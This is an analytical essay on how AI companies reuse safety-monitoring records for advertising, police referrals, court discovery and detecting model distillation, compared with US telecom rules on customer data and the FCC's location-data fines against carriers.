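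OpenAI didn't initially offer personalised advertisements in the European Economic Area or Switzerland, so Pogorelec's description was right for most of Europe. Even there, software chooses the "generic" advertisements based on what the user has just written. If a user refuses personalisation, the software doesn't use old conversations to choose advertisements, but it still uses the current one.

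### Meta's use of AI chats

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, offers less choice. Since 16 December 2025 it has used people's conversations with its AI features to personalise the posts and advertisements they see. In its announcement, Meta (2025) says that someone who chats about hiking might see hiking groups, friends' posts about trails or advertisements for boots.

Users can limit advertisements on particular topics and block individual advertisers, but MacRumors (2025) reports that the only way to keep AI chats out of targeting is not to use Meta AI. Chats from before 16 December are exempt. WhatsApp chats with Meta AI don't affect a user's other Meta accounts unless the user has linked the accounts. Meta introduced the change in "most regions", without naming the exceptions.

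| | ChatGPT, US | ChatGPT, Europe: generic | ChatGPT, Europe: personalised | Meta AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data | Current chat, general location, language; with personalisation, also past chats, memory and reactions to advertisements | Current chat, location, time of day, device type | Current and past chats, reactions to advertisements, information from advertisers | Conversations with the AI, alongside other activity on Meta's apps |
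| Legal basis | No general federal requirement | Legitimate interests | Consent | Not stated in the announcement |
| Choice | Turn personalisation off, accept tighter limits or pay | Accept tighter limits or pay | Give or refuse consent | No opt-out except not using the AI |

Meta's revised policy also lets it use the same AI interactions for personalisation and for "safety, integrity, and security", according to *Instagram begins use of AI interactions to personalise experiences and ads* (Naidu, 2025). This doesn't show that Meta's advertising system receives safety scores.

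### One age estimate, two uses

OpenAI describes age prediction as an "extra safety check". According to its guide to age prediction, if the system predicts that an account belongs to someone under 18, ChatGPT reduces sexual, violent and other sensitive content, and OpenAI won't show advertisements in the account. OpenAI also tells advertisers that it won't show ads in these accounts, and names age prediction as one of the ways it excludes minors.

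Using age estimates to protect teenagers from advertising is easy to defend. It is close to the original purpose of the estimates, and adults mistaken for teenagers would be shielded from advertising too, which many would welcome. This reuse would probably pass the GDPR's compatibility test, even though OpenAI's European policy lists age estimation under legal duties and safety, not under advertising.

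The age estimate can also allow advertisements to be shown. OpenAI limits advertisements with mature content to "eligible logged-in users". It doesn't define eligibility there, but a prediction that someone is an adult presumably helps them qualify.

A less obvious problem is that advertising gives the company a financial interest in the classifier's mistakes. Let $p$ be the estimated probability that a user is under 18, $C_m$ the cost of treating a minor as an adult, and $C_a$ the cost of treating an adult as a minor. The company minimises its expected cost by applying teen protections when $pC_m > (1-p)C_a$, or

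$$p > \frac{C_a}{C_a+C_m}.$$

If $C_m$ is 9 and $C_a$ is 1, the company protects every account with more than a 10% chance of belonging to a minor. If lost advertising income raises $C_a$ to 2, the threshold rises to about 18%. An account with a 15% chance would then lose its teen protections, including those unrelated to advertising. These numbers are invented, and there is no evidence that income affects OpenAI's threshold. A company could remove the temptation by keeping its advertising staff out of decisions about the threshold.

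Where the option is available, adults who don't want OpenAI to estimate their age can verify it through Persona, an outside company, with a selfie or an identity document. OpenAI then stops running age prediction on the account, but the user has had to provide more reliable information about their age.

### Which chats get no advertisements

OpenAI's *Ad policies* (2026) divides conversations unsuitable for advertising into two groups. "Brand-unsafe" conversations include requests for phishing or weapons, hateful content and anything else that violates the company's Usage Policies. "Sensitive user contexts" include significant mental health distress, loneliness, grief, unhealthy dependence on ChatGPT and "serious financial hardship". The company considers whether the subject is central to the chat and whether someone has disclosed a sensitive personal situation. A passing mention may not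 be enough to block an advertisement.

The first group overlaps heavily with what safety classifiers are designed to detect. An advertisement probably wouldn't appear with the bank employee's request for a phishing email, because phishing is on the list and an educational purpose doesn't automatically make a chat eligible.

OpenAI doesn't say whether it screens chats for advertising with its safety classifiers, separate models or some combination, though it would be natural to use one classifier for both safety and advertising. Its mention of "LLMs and classifiers" refers to how it reviews advertisements, web pages and advertisers.

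In February OpenAI said that advertisements couldn't appear near "sensitive or regulated topics like health, mental health or politics". In April it stopped automatically blocking them in conversations seeking medical, legal or financial advice, though it still blocked them in sensitive conversations. Search Engine Journal points out that the rules no longer keep advertisements away from medical advice as the launch announcement describes. A general question about knee braces can now carry an advertisement, while a person's own serious illness should still prevent one. To apply this rule, the software has to distinguish people who are curious about an illness from people who have it, which is more intrusive than recognising the topic.

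### A conversation about debt and depression

Suppose an American with a free account asks ChatGPT how to pay off $9,000 of credit-card debt. OpenAI must first check whether the account can receive advertisements, which depends on the plan and the user's known or predicted age. The safety classifiers also process the message and presumably don't flag it.

The placement check must then classify whether the debt amounts to serious financial hardship. If it classifies the conversation as only a request for financial advice, an advertisement can appear. OpenAI bans advertisements for debt settlement and credit repair, but it permits some budgeting apps and may approve American companies that offer personal loans.

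OpenAI chooses between advertisements with a "relevance-weighted, second-price auction". It doesn't publish the formula, but in a common version the software multiplies each bid by the advertisement's relevance and shows the advertisement with the highest score. The winner pays just enough to beat the runner-up. Suppose a budgeting app bids \$3 per click with a relevance of 0.8, and a lender bids \$4 with a relevance of 0.5. The app scores 2.4 and the lender scores 2.0, so the app wins and pays $2.0/0.8 = \$2.50$ per click.

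Even if the lender had won, it wouldn't have seen the conversation. But advertisers can give OpenAI "context hints" about the chats they want and add tracking labels to their web links. A lender that used the hint "paying off credit cards" for one labelled link could guess what anyone who clicked it had been discussing. The guess might be wrong, because OpenAI doesn't guarantee that an ad will appear in a chat that matches its hint.

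The user then writes that he has missed two rent payments, his depression has returned and he can't get out of bed. A self-harm classifier might give this a moderate score without raising a flag, since he hasn't mentioned hurting himself. Under its broader placement rules, OpenAI should still block the advertisement, because his housing, finances and mental health are each a reason to do so.

To reach that result, the system has to infer that a real person is in distress. It might block advertisements whenever the strength of this inference, $s$, reaches a threshold. A different system could use $s$ to calculate the lender's relevance. If distressed people clicked on loan advertisements more often, the lender's relevance might rise from 0.5 to 0.7. The lender's score would then be 2.8, and it would win at a price of $2.4/0.7 \approx \$3.43$ per click. The company could make this change without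 new data or a new classifier.

OpenAI's rules clearly forbid a loan advertisement in that chat. They are less clear about what happens if the same man starts a new chat about cheap laptops the next day. Advertisements can appear there, and if personalisation and memory are on, OpenAI may choose them partly from recent chats. The placement rules control where an advertisement appears, but they contain no ban on using a blocked chat to choose advertisements elsewhere.

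OpenAI says in its US privacy policy that it doesn't process sensitive data "for the purpose of inferring characteristics about you". This probably protects data about depression but may not protect data about debt, because the sentence doesn't define sensitive data.

Meta instead promises not to use conversations about health, religion, politics and several other topics to target advertisements, wherever the advertisements would appear. It would therefore not use what the man said about his depression to target advertisements on the second day as well as the first. But Meta's examples of these topics don't include debt, so it could apparently show him a loan advertisement because he had talked about owing money.

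### Misuse flags and targeting

Neither OpenAI's published terms nor Meta's announcement shows that either company uses misuse flags to target advertisements. OpenAI's list of advertising signals covers chats, memories, reactions to advertisements and basic details such as location, but not flags or safety scores. However, OpenAI also refers to "select signals from your broader ChatGPT experience", which is vague enough that it could include them.

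The documented uses of safety judgements in advertising are all to withhold advertisements. OpenAI does not show advertisements to users it predicts are minors or in chats that violate its rules. Twitter and Facebook, by contrast, used phone numbers collected for account security to choose who would see an advertisement.

### Hitzig's warning and OpenAI's promises

Zoë Hitzig, an OpenAI researcher who had worked for two years on safety policies and on how the company built and priced its models, resigned on the day the American ad test began. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI researcher quits over slippery slope of ChatGPT ads* (2026) reports that she objects to advertising built on what people have confided to ChatGPT about their health, relationships and religious beliefs, though she doesn't think advertising is wrong in itself and accepts that models are expensive to run. In a *New York Times* essay,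 she called these disclosures an "archive of human candor" and warned that advertising based on them could manipulate people. The Decoder's *OpenAI researcher quit over ads because she doesn't trust her former employer* stresses her doubt that OpenAI will keep its promises.

OpenAI promises that advertisements won't influence ChatGPT's answers, that it won't sell users' data or show their chats to advertisers, and that it will always offer a way to avoid advertisements. It also says that it puts users' trust ahead of revenue and doesn't try to maximise the time people spend in ChatGPT. These promises still allow OpenAI's own software to use a chat to choose an advertisement, which is what worries Hitzig.

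OpenAI's main promises were still in place in late 2026, but some of the details had changed. OpenAI relaxed its rule on medical, legal and financial advice within two months of Hitzig's resignation. In February it had promised "guardrails to prevent narrow ads targeting", but by August it offered "custom audiences", which usually means lists of specific customers an advertiser wants to reach. Such lists can be large, so offering them doesn't necessarily break the promise, but the August announcement doesn't mention a minimum size.

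OpenAI also has strong reasons to earn more from advertising. PPC Land (2026) reports an internal target of $2.4 billion in advertising revenue for the year. All this gives some support to Hitzig's prediction that commercial pressure would weaken the rules, though it doesn't show that the company has manipulated anyone.

Some of the early criticism now applies less. In January the University of Sydney (2026) complained that OpenAI hadn't explained what counted as "sensitive", and imagined a stressed user seeing an advertisement for alcohol. OpenAI now bans advertisements for alcohol and gambling, and in November it published a much more detailed list of sensitive situations, though it still decides for itself when hardship becomes "serious".

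### Protection that depends on sensitive inferences

If a chatbot carries advertising, there is a strong case for using safety classifiers to keep ads out of conversations with distressed users. Otherwise, a man who can't get out of bed might see an ad for an expensive loan. Critics of advertising and OpenAI's managers would presumably agree that this is worse than having software recognise his distress.

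Keeping ads out of sensitive chats requires the company to look constantly for signs of depression, grief and debt. This gives it a commercial reason to improve those inferences, and it may later find other uses for them. The exclusion also benefits advertisers, who may not want their names beside a conversation about suicide, and OpenAI presents it to them under the heading "Brand safety". But a classifier that protects brands doesn't always serve users equally well, because an advertiser may care more about avoiding profanity than about detecting subtle signs of loneliness.

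European law complicates even the use of classifiers to withhold advertisements, because a legitimate interest is not enough to justify processing health data. A check that labels a chat as showing mental distress arguably creates such data, even if its only effect is to block an advertisement. OpenAI could reply that it classifies the conversation and not the person, but that reply is weaker for a rule that depends on whether the person is vulnerable.

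A company could reduce the risk by showing advertisements only in conversations about a short list of harmless subjects, such as recipes and travel. It would still need to check for users who ask for recipes because of an eating disorder, but it would have to examine far fewer conversations for signs of distress.

The company could also keep the detailed scores away from the system that selects advertisements and tell it only yes or no. OpenAI lists more than twenty reasons to withhold advertisements, so a no alone wouldn't reveal whether the user was depressed, had sworn repeatedly or had asked about vaping. If the company deleted the answer when the chat ended, it couldn't build a history of the days when a user was too distressed to see advertisements. OpenAI's advertising policies don't say how long it keeps the result of this check or which other systems can use it.

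## Use of safety records by police, in lawsuits and against competitors

Police obtain chats when a provider's staff fear violence and volunteer them, or when a court orders the provider to hand them over. Unlike using safety records for advertising, complying with a search warrant is not optional. People suing in civil cases can get court orders too. Providers also use safety monitoring to protect their own business, mainly against companies that copy their models. Companies and courts have confirmed examples of all these uses, so there is less need to guess from policy wording than there was with advertising.

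### Reporting a user to the police

In June 2025 OpenAI's software flagged the ChatGPT account of Jesse Van Rootselaar for conversations about gun violence. Staff reviewed the account, and OpenAI closed it but didn't tell the police. On 10 February 2026 Van Rootselaar shot dead eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, six of them at the secondary school, before killing herself. The people suing OpenAI say that two employees who reviewed the account thought she posed a credible threat and recommended contacting the Canadian authorities (McIntyre, 2026, *OpenAI asks judge to throw out Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits*).

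O’Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice-president of global policy, wrote to Canada's AI minister that the company hadn't found "credible and imminent planning", which was its threshold for going to the police. The attacker had also opened a second account despite OpenAI's system for catching people it had banned, and the company discovered this only after her name became public.

Since April 2026, OpenAI has said that it notifies the police when conversations indicate "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others". The threshold is still "imminent" and "credible", but a user no longer has to mention a target, a weapon and a time for staff to conclude that violence may be close. Ordinary reviewers refer serious cases for a deeper investigation, which uses structured criteria and, in difficult cases, advice from mental health and behavioural experts. They would presumably not refer the bank employee's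 phishing email.

The shooting may not have caused this change. In her letter of 26 February, O'Leary dated the work on new criteria to "several months" earlier, which would put it before the attack but probably after OpenAI decided not to refer the account. Global News' *OpenAI says Tumbler Ridge shooter would be flagged to police today* reports that OpenAI didn't answer when asked for the exact date. After the attack, the company promised direct contacts with Canadian police and said it would refer the same account if it found it today.

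Companies can also reassess old records under a new reporting threshold. The minister asked OpenAI to review messages it had flagged over the previous year, according to The Logic's *Ottawa demands OpenAI revisit ChatGPT messages flagged for safety reasons*, and Altman told him that reassessments were already under way. Someone whose chat a reviewer decided not to report in 2025 could therefore face a police visit in 2026, even if they had sent no more messages.

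There is a good argument that reporting a violent threat to the police isn't reuse at all, because OpenAI checks chats for violence in order to prevent it, and closing a user's account doesn't stop them from carrying out an attack. One of the GDPR's recitals also supports limited reporting, since it treats telling the authorities about a possible crime or threat "in individual cases" as a legitimate interest. Digital Watch's *ChatGPT safety checks may trigger police action* explains that OpenAI's earlier rule did not extend to people with suicidal thoughts, whom the company directed to professional help without contacting the police.

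OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September 2026. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, notes that the company didn't say which countries received them, how many led to arrests, or how the total compared with earlier quarters. Without those figures, nobody outside OpenAI can tell how often its referrals lead police to visit someone harmless. The company has promised reports every six months, starting in early 2027, but hasn't said which figures they will include.

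One of the cases OpenAI links to as evidence of success involves a Brazilian farmer. OpenAI passed information about him to the FBI, which sent it to Brazil's justice ministry. Police accused him of discussing plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack officers. He spent 54 days in custody and then went home with an electronic bracelet. His lawyer says he is not guilty and that investigators received only the farmer's messages, without ChatGPT's replies. If so, investigators lacked evidence that could show whether two months of violent text was a plan, a story or a conversation the chatbot had encouraged.

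Anthropic reports users as well. In *‘You are never truly anonymous’*, Constantin (2026) describes how deputies arrested a Florida woman at home after the company reported a chat in which she allegedly threatened to "shoot up" a sheriff's office. In a consultant's blog post, *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can*, Brinsa (2026) counts one other referral in the same six weeks, over an alleged threat to Anthropic's chief executive. Brinsa says the company has published no threshold for either referral.

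### When reporting becomes surveillance

A police officer normally needs a reason to suspect someone before reading that person's letters. With chatbots, software reads everyone's messages to find out whom to suspect. Critics can accept every individual report of a murder plot and still object to checking the messages of hundreds of millions of people who aren't planning one.

In the United States, constitutional limits on searches bind the government and mostly don't apply to a private company checking its own service. The argument that a company is acting privately gets weaker the more the government directs the checking. US law avoids this problem by requiring providers to report child sexual abuse material without requiring them to look for it. Even without that requirement, OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* lists 126,597 reports to the national clearinghouse in the first half of 2026.

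The Canadian government introduced Bill C-34 in June 2026. It would require chatbot companies to set up crisis intervention protocols for cases involving self-harm, suicide or violence, according to The Canadian Press' *Feds’ AI bill good ‘first step’* (2026). The Justice Centre for Constitutional Freedoms (2026), a campaign group, argues that responses of this kind may breach Canadians' protection against unreasonable search and seizure. It also objects to a separate bill that would let police obtain subscriber information on reasonable suspicion instead of the current standard, reasonable grounds to believe.

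Lawsuits create pressure in the same direction. By November 2026 OpenAI faced 41 lawsuits over Tumbler Ridge, and it has asked a federal judge in California to dismiss them all. *B.C. sues OpenAI* (Sharma, 2026) explains that British Columbia relies on *Tarasoff*, a 1976 California ruling that psychotherapists can have a duty to protect people their patients threaten. The province also claims that OpenAI publicly undertook to detect and refer threats, then did so carelessly. McIntyre reports OpenAI's reply that neither the company nor ChatGPT is a licensed psychotherapist. No court has decided whether such a duty applies to an AI company.

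If the families win, a provider that missed an attack could face dozens of claims, while a needless police visit would cost it almost nothing. It would then have a financial incentive to report nearly everyone it had doubts about. In *Archive for March, 2026*, the Canadian law professor Geist (2026) similarly warns that liability would encourage "heightened corporate surveillance". Geist prefers consistent standards and yearly public totals of disclosures to the authorities.

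However, when the threshold was left to OpenAI, staff disagreed about a threat to life, and other staff settled the matter under rules the public couldn't see. The Tyee (2026) argues that human review of flags means little when nobody outside the company can examine the criteria. A narrow legal threshold, with published error rates, would address more of these objections than either no reporting or a general duty to report.

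Supporters of notice and choice would permit referrals to the police that a provider has clearly announced. Supporters of purpose limitation would permit referrals for serious threats but would bar reviewers from passing on evidence of, say, drug use found while checking for violence. Systems that leave nothing to reuse would make referrals difficult. Under OpenAI's Private Safety Processing, for example, the customer would have to call the police because OpenAI's staff couldn't read the text.

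### Warrants for chats

OpenAI (2026) requires American police to have a search warrant or its equivalent to obtain the text of chats. A subpoena can be enough for account details, such as a name, an email address or payment information. OpenAI may disclose data without a warrant or subpoena in an emergency that threatens someone's life or physical safety. It tells the user before disclosing anything unless the law forbids this or there are exceptional reasons not to.

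Police can also ask OpenAI to preserve data for 90 days, and then for another 90, while they seek a warrant. The company may then keep a chat that it would otherwise have deleted.

| Government requests received | OpenAI, July–Dec 2024 | OpenAI, July–Dec 2025 | OpenAI, Jan–June 2026 | Anthropic, July–Dec 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Account details only | 57 | 224 | 620 | 20 |
| Text of chats | 13 | 75 | 146 | 2 |
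| Emergency | 1 | 10 | 28 | 0 |

Requests to OpenAI for the text of chats grew elevenfold in eighteen months, though ChatGPT's growth may explain part of the increase. In the second half of 2025, OpenAI disclosed data in response to 62 of the 75 requests for text but only one of the ten emergency requests. In the same period, Anthropic disclosed data in response to both of the requests for text it received and seven of the 20 requests for account details.

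These totals exclude the reports that OpenAI makes voluntarily. It made more than 200 of those in a single quarter, so it may now contact the authorities about violence more often than governments demand the text of a chat. The totals also exclude secret national security demands, because American law lets companies publish those only as broad ranges. OpenAI's range for the second half of 2025 was 0 to 249.

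A warrant can cover prompts that the safety software wasn't looking for. In October 2025 Forbes reported what it called the first known federal warrant asking OpenAI to identify a user from prompts. A suspected administrator of child abuse websites had mentioned ChatGPT to an undercover agent and repeated some of his prompts, including one about Sherlock Holmes meeting a *Star Trek* character. Investigators asked OpenAI for the account behind those harmless prompts, though they had other evidence of who he was.

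The suspected crime was very serious, and few people would object to the result, but the method would work equally well for a leaked memo or an anonymous political post. If criminals later attacked the bank with a similar email, detectives might reasonably ask for everything the provider held on phishing requests from the bank's staff, including the bank employee's chat, which it had kept only because a classifier made a mistake.

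### The New York Times orders

The largest known demand for chatbot records came from a copyright dispute. The New York Times sued OpenAI in December 2023 for training models on its articles, and other publishers brought related claims. The plaintiffs sought other people's ChatGPT conversations to see how often the chatbot reproduced their journalism.

In a lawsuit over newspaper articles, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI on 13 May 2025 to preserve as evidence output logs that it would otherwise delete. The order covered consumers' deleted and temporary chats, as well as the ordinary API logs that OpenAI keeps briefly to monitor abuse. OpenAI objected that the order conflicted with its privacy commitments, but those commitments did not bind the court.

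OpenAI's duty to preserve newly deleted data ended on 26 September 2025, as a court order of 9 October confirmed. The company still had to keep the data it had already saved. OpenAI said it stored this data separately and that only a small, audited legal and security team could access it.

The parties also disagreed over which conversations the publishers could read. The publishers had asked for 120 million, and OpenAI had offered a random sample of 20 million from December 2022 to November 2024. It later proposed to search the sample itself and hand over only the relevant chats. Wang refused, and on 7 November 2025 she ordered OpenAI to produce all 20 million after removing identifying details. She kept the order in place in December, and District Judge Sidney Stein upheld it on 5 January 2026.

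OpenAI had argued that at least 99.99% of the chats had nothing to do with the case. By that estimate, the publishers' lawyers and experts would receive no more than 2,000 relevant conversations and almost 20 million irrelevant ones. The publishers reasonably answered that OpenAI would control what they could find if it chose the search terms, and that they needed ordinary chats to estimate how common copying was. Stein thought the smaller sample, the removal of identities and the court's limits on access protected users well enough. He also noted that users had given OpenAI their messages voluntarily, unlike people whose calls the government had wiretapped.

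Anonymising chats protects people less than anonymising a table of names and addresses. Software can delete the bank customer's name from the pasted complaint, but the complaint might still describe an unusual job, a small town and a dispute that a local reader would recognise. Users couldn't refuse, and most of them probably never knew whether their chats were in the sample.

Parties to a lawsuit can also request chats. OpenAI (2026) accepts civil subpoenas that come through the California courts, says it will notify users where this is legal and appropriate, and may object if a litigant hasn't first tried to get the data from the opponent. Its totals for government requests don't include these subpoenas. In the Tumbler Ridge cases, OpenAI is trying to keep thousands of the attacker's messages out of public view, according to McIntyre. Using the records in these cases is much closer to their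 original purpose, because the dispute is about whether the monitoring worked.

Altman has argued that conversations with AI deserve the kind of legal protection given to conversations with doctors and lawyers. Such protection would shield them from subpoenas better than any privacy policy. His position is in slight tension with OpenAI's argument that a therapist's duty to protect others shouldn't apply to it, although a legislature could grant the protection without the duty.

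Notice can warn people that courts may demand their chats, but it doesn't let them refuse. Purpose limitation helps mainly by making the provider delete data sooner, because a valid law or court order overrides it. Police in Singapore used such legal powers to get contact-tracing data, and European governments have made similar demands for stored telephone records. The best evidence for the third view is that Wang's preservation order didn't apply to customers with zero-data-retention (ZDR) agreements. These agreements don't give complete protection, because a court that can forbid deletion might one day order a provider to start recording.

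### Catching companies that copy a model

In distillation, a developer sends a large number of prompts to a strong model and trains a weaker one to give the same answers. Developers often do this with their own models to make cheaper versions. Anthropic and OpenAI forbid customers from using their models' answers to build competing models.

A single request for distillation usually looks innocent, because paying customers also ask models to "solve this programming problem and explain each step". The provider has to look for accounts that share a payment method or network address, send similar prompts at the same times, or concentrate heavily on one skill. Spam networks show largely the same signs.

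On 23 February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of distilling Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and more than 16 million exchanges. It attributed over 150,000 exchanges to DeepSeek, over 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and over 13 million to MiniMax. The average was about 700 exchanges per account, which a busy programmer could easily reach, so counting messages wouldn't have been enough to detect the copying. One network that resold access ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the copying with unrelated customers' requests.

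Anthropic learned a lot about its rivals from the detection. It said that it had traced DeepSeek's accounts to particular researchers through request metadata, and had matched Moonshot's to the public profiles of senior staff. It caught MiniMax before the company had released the model it was training, and saw it redirect almost half of its traffic to a new version of Claude within 24 hours. Fraud investigators need some of this information. It would also interest Anthropic's product managers, although there is no evidence that any of them used it.

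Anthropic presented the copying as a national security issue. It argued that copied models may lack safeguards against helping with biological weapons or cyberattacks, that foreign governments could use them for military work and surveillance, and that copying undermines American limits on exports of advanced chips. The danger would spread further if a developer released a copied model for anyone to download.

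The harm is arguably mostly commercial. Anthropic said the campaigns targeted programming, reasoning and the use of software tools, all of which it sells. A rival that copies these skills saves money and may take its customers. The same skills can also help a hacker, so the security argument has some merit, but Anthropic's figures measure how much the companies copied, not how much more dangerous their models became. The fraudulent accounts are a stronger reason to act, because the provider can investigate fraud without proving that the resulting model threatens anyone.

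In January 2026 Anthropic blocked outside programs that imitated its own Claude Code in order to use customers' Claude subscriptions. Thariq Shihipar, a Claude Code engineer, said on X that these programs broke the terms of service and produced unusual traffic, and that abuse filters had automatically banned some of the accounts using them. The customers mostly wanted to use Claude in a program they liked better. Anthropic had technical reasons for the block, since it couldn't easily diagnose problems in software it didn't make. But it also had a clear financial interest in blocking these programs, because a flat-rate subscription could give heavy users far more text than the same money would buy through the API.

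The June 2026 version of OpenAI's European policy allows it to share personal data with "industry peers" to protect its rights or property, or if it decides "in our sole discretion" that someone has broken its terms. Anthropic said in February that it was sharing technical signs of distillation with other AI developers and cloud companies. Sharing helps stop a banned network from moving to another provider. It could also cause a programmer to lose access to several models at once, with no obvious place to appeal, if one company's filter wrongly linked them to a rival.

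A notice standard would permit nearly all of this, because the provider tells customers in its terms that they may not build competing models or misuse a subscription. Purpose limitation would permit searching for fraudulent accounts, but not sharing the results with product and sales teams. It would also require the provider to justify using an abuse filter against paying customers who use unapproved software. The GDPR would help the researchers whom Anthropic identified more than it would help their employers, because it protects personal data, not company secrets.

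Storing safety records with the customer works poorly for detecting distillation, because the company copying the model is the customer and would hold the evidence and receive the alert. A provider trying to avoid keeping reusable data would have to rely on metadata such as payment details and network addresses, but these can also reveal a competitor's plans.

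## What happened to emergency and crime-fighting data in telecommunications

Phone companies have long held the kind of metadata that an AI provider would have to rely on if it stored no text. They know whom a customer calls, for how long and from where. They need these details to connect calls and send bills, and also use them to find people who dial emergency numbers and to catch fraud. In 1996 the United States limited other uses of this information, so there are thirty years of experience with the kind of rule that supporters of purpose limitation want for safety records.

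### Section 222

The rule is section 222 of the Communications Act, which protects "customer proprietary network information". This covers the quantity, technical configuration, type, destination, location and amount of use of a phone service, if the carrier, or phone company, obtained the information "solely by virtue of the carrier-customer relationship". It also covers details in phone bills. The section therefore protects a list of the numbers someone called, but what they said on those calls is protected by other laws.

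Under Section 222, a carrier may use information that identifies a customer only to provide the service the information came from, or services needed to provide that service, unless the customer approves another use or the law requires one. Carriers have more freedom to use aggregate data that doesn't identify customers. A carrier that receives another carrier's confidential information in order to provide a service may not use it for its own marketing. No equivalent federal rule protects a company that buys access to an AI model from a provider it also competes with.

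A carrier doesn't need approval to use customer data to protect its rights or property, or to protect users and other carriers from "fraudulent, abusive, or unlawful use" of the service. In 1999 Congress added location to the definition of protected customer data and created an exception for emergencies. A carrier may give a caller's location to the emergency services answering the call, and to close family or a guardian in an emergency that involves a risk of death or serious injury. It may also give the location to database companies, but only to help deliver emergency services. Any other use of a caller's location requires the customer's "express prior authorization".

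The fraud exception closely resembles what AI providers call safety monitoring. If a similar statute covered AI providers, they could check the bank employee's chat for phishing but couldn't use it to choose advertisements without the employee's approval. Whether they could use the chat to train a general model would still be disputed, because they could argue that improving the model is part of providing the service.

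### How a sheriff tracked phones without a warrant

A mobile phone has to stay in contact with nearby towers to receive calls, so carriers generally know where their customers are at all times. Judge Nathan (2025) writes in *Verizon Communications Inc. v. Federal Communications Commission* that Verizon sold access to this information until March 2019. Two intermediaries, LocationSmart and Zumigo, bought access and resold it to other companies for approved uses, such as roadside assistance, marketing to people near a shop, and fraud prevention. AT&T, T-Mobile and Sprint also sold access through intermediaries.

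The programme relied on customers' consent, not on the exceptions for fraud and emergencies. But Verizon mostly didn't ask customers itself. Its contracts required the companies at the end of the chain to ask, and an outside auditor compared those companies' location requests with their consent records every day. Both sets of records came from the companies being audited, so a company that invented a customer's consent would have passed. An internal report warned Verizon of this in 2017.

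One company in the chain, Securus, provided phone services to prisons. Verizon had approved Securus for a different use, but Securus let law enforcement officers look up a phone's location if they uploaded a warrant or other legal document. It didn't review the documents. Cory Hutcheson, a sheriff in Missouri, uploaded his health and car insurance policies and pages from training manuals, and got the locations he wanted, including those of 11 Verizon customers.

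The New York Times reported this on 10 May 2018. Verizon cut off Securus the next day but kept selling location data to 58 other companies for more than six months, and to another five for more than ten months, under what the regulator considered effectively the same system.

### Emergency data and bounty hunters

LocationSmart had also left a demonstration online that could find almost any mobile phone in North America, as Constantin (2026) recalls in *Verizon cannot claw back its $47mn location data fine*. In January 2019 a bounty hunter found a test phone for the news site Motherboard, which had paid him \$300.

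A month later Motherboard reported a case closer to the reuse of safety data. A company called CerCareOne had sold the locations of AT&T, T-Mobile and Sprint customers to about 250 bounty hunters and related businesses until 2017. One customer had made more than 18,000 requests in about a year. Some of the locations came from assisted GPS, in which the phone network helps a phone work out its position from satellite signals. Assisted GPS is much more precise than estimating a position from the nearest tower, and can sometimes place a person inside a particular building.

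Carriers had built this ability into their networks largely because federal rules required them to locate people who call 911, the American emergency number. Ordinary map apps also use assisted GPS, so the bounty hunters may not have obtained records of actual emergency calls. A rule that covered only those stored records would not have covered the bounty hunters' use of the location capability itself, just as a rule about deleting chats would not stop a provider from reusing its safety classifiers.

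### The fines and the appeals

The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates American telecommunications, told the carriers in February 2020 that they had probably broken the law. It fined them on 29 April 2024, almost six years after the Times article. According to the FCC (2024), each carrier tried to shift its duty to obtain consent to the companies that received the data, and often nobody obtained valid consent. The announcement describes the Securus case but doesn't mention the emergency-grade locations.

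| Carrier | Fine | Appeal court, 2025 | Position on 7 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| T-Mobile | \$80 million | D.C. Circuit upheld the fine | Supreme Court refused to help it seek a refund |
| Sprint, now part of T-Mobile | \$12 million | D.C. Circuit upheld the fine | Same as T-Mobile |
| AT&T | \$57 million | Fifth Circuit cancelled the fine | Supreme Court reversed that decision; AT&T still seeks a refund |
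| Verizon | \$47 million | Second Circuit upheld the fine | Supreme Court agreed, then refused to reopen the refund question |

The size of the fines depended on how the FCC counted violations, because the law limits the penalty for one continuing violation to about \$2 million. Verizon argued that it had made a single mistake by keeping flawed policies. Under that method of counting, a carrier could have sold everyone's location to hundreds of companies and been fined for only one violation. The FCC instead counted 63 violations, one for each company that still had access more than 30 days after the Times article, for an average of about \$744,000 each. Even so, the total was only about three hours of Verizon's revenue, based on its 2024 revenue of roughly \$135 billion.

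### The dispute over jury trials

The appeal courts disagreed about who may impose a fine, not about whether carriers may sell locations. The carriers argued that the FCC had violated the Seventh Amendment to the US Constitution, which guarantees a jury in many civil cases, by fining them without one. The Fifth Circuit agreed and cancelled AT&T's fine. The other two courts held that the carriers could have had a jury trial by refusing to pay and waiting for the Justice Department to sue.

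On 4 June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled 8–1 for the FCC. The Congressional Research Service's *FCC v. AT&T* (2026) explains that the FCC won because its fines aren't binding. A carrier that refuses to pay owes no interest and faces no extra penalty, and the FCC can't hold the unpaid fine against it in other proceedings. The Justice Department has five years to sue, and would have to prove the whole case to a jury. Justice Thomas, the dissenter, agreed about the jury but would have returned the carriers' money because they had paid it believing they had to. The FCC had written in its orders that payment "shall be made" within 30 days.

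Broadband Breakfast's *Supreme Court Upholds FCC Fine Powers* reports that Chief Justice Roberts expressed no view on whether the orders had misled the carriers into paying. The Supreme Court refused Verizon's request on 17 August and T-Mobile's on 7 December. The Fifth Circuit will hear AT&T's request on 2 February 2027, according to *Supreme Court Denies T-Mobile Request to Pursue FCC Fine Refund* (Neenan, 2026).

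The FCC won the case but may find its fines harder to collect. Carriers now know they can decline to pay, and the Justice Department may not think every privacy violation is worth a trial. But litigation is expensive for carriers too, and some will presumably still pay to avoid the publicity.

### Does section 222 protect a phone between calls?

The privacy question was whether section 222 covers a phone's location when the phone is not on a call. *FCC Fines Wireless Carriers $200 Million for Sharing Access to Location Data* (Broadband Breakfast, 2024) reports that Brendan Carr, then an FCC commissioner, thought the carriers' programmes fell outside the section. Carr now chairs the FCC, which nevertheless defended AT&T's fine in September 2026, according to *FCC Not Interested in $57 Million Refund for AT&T* (Neenan, 2026).

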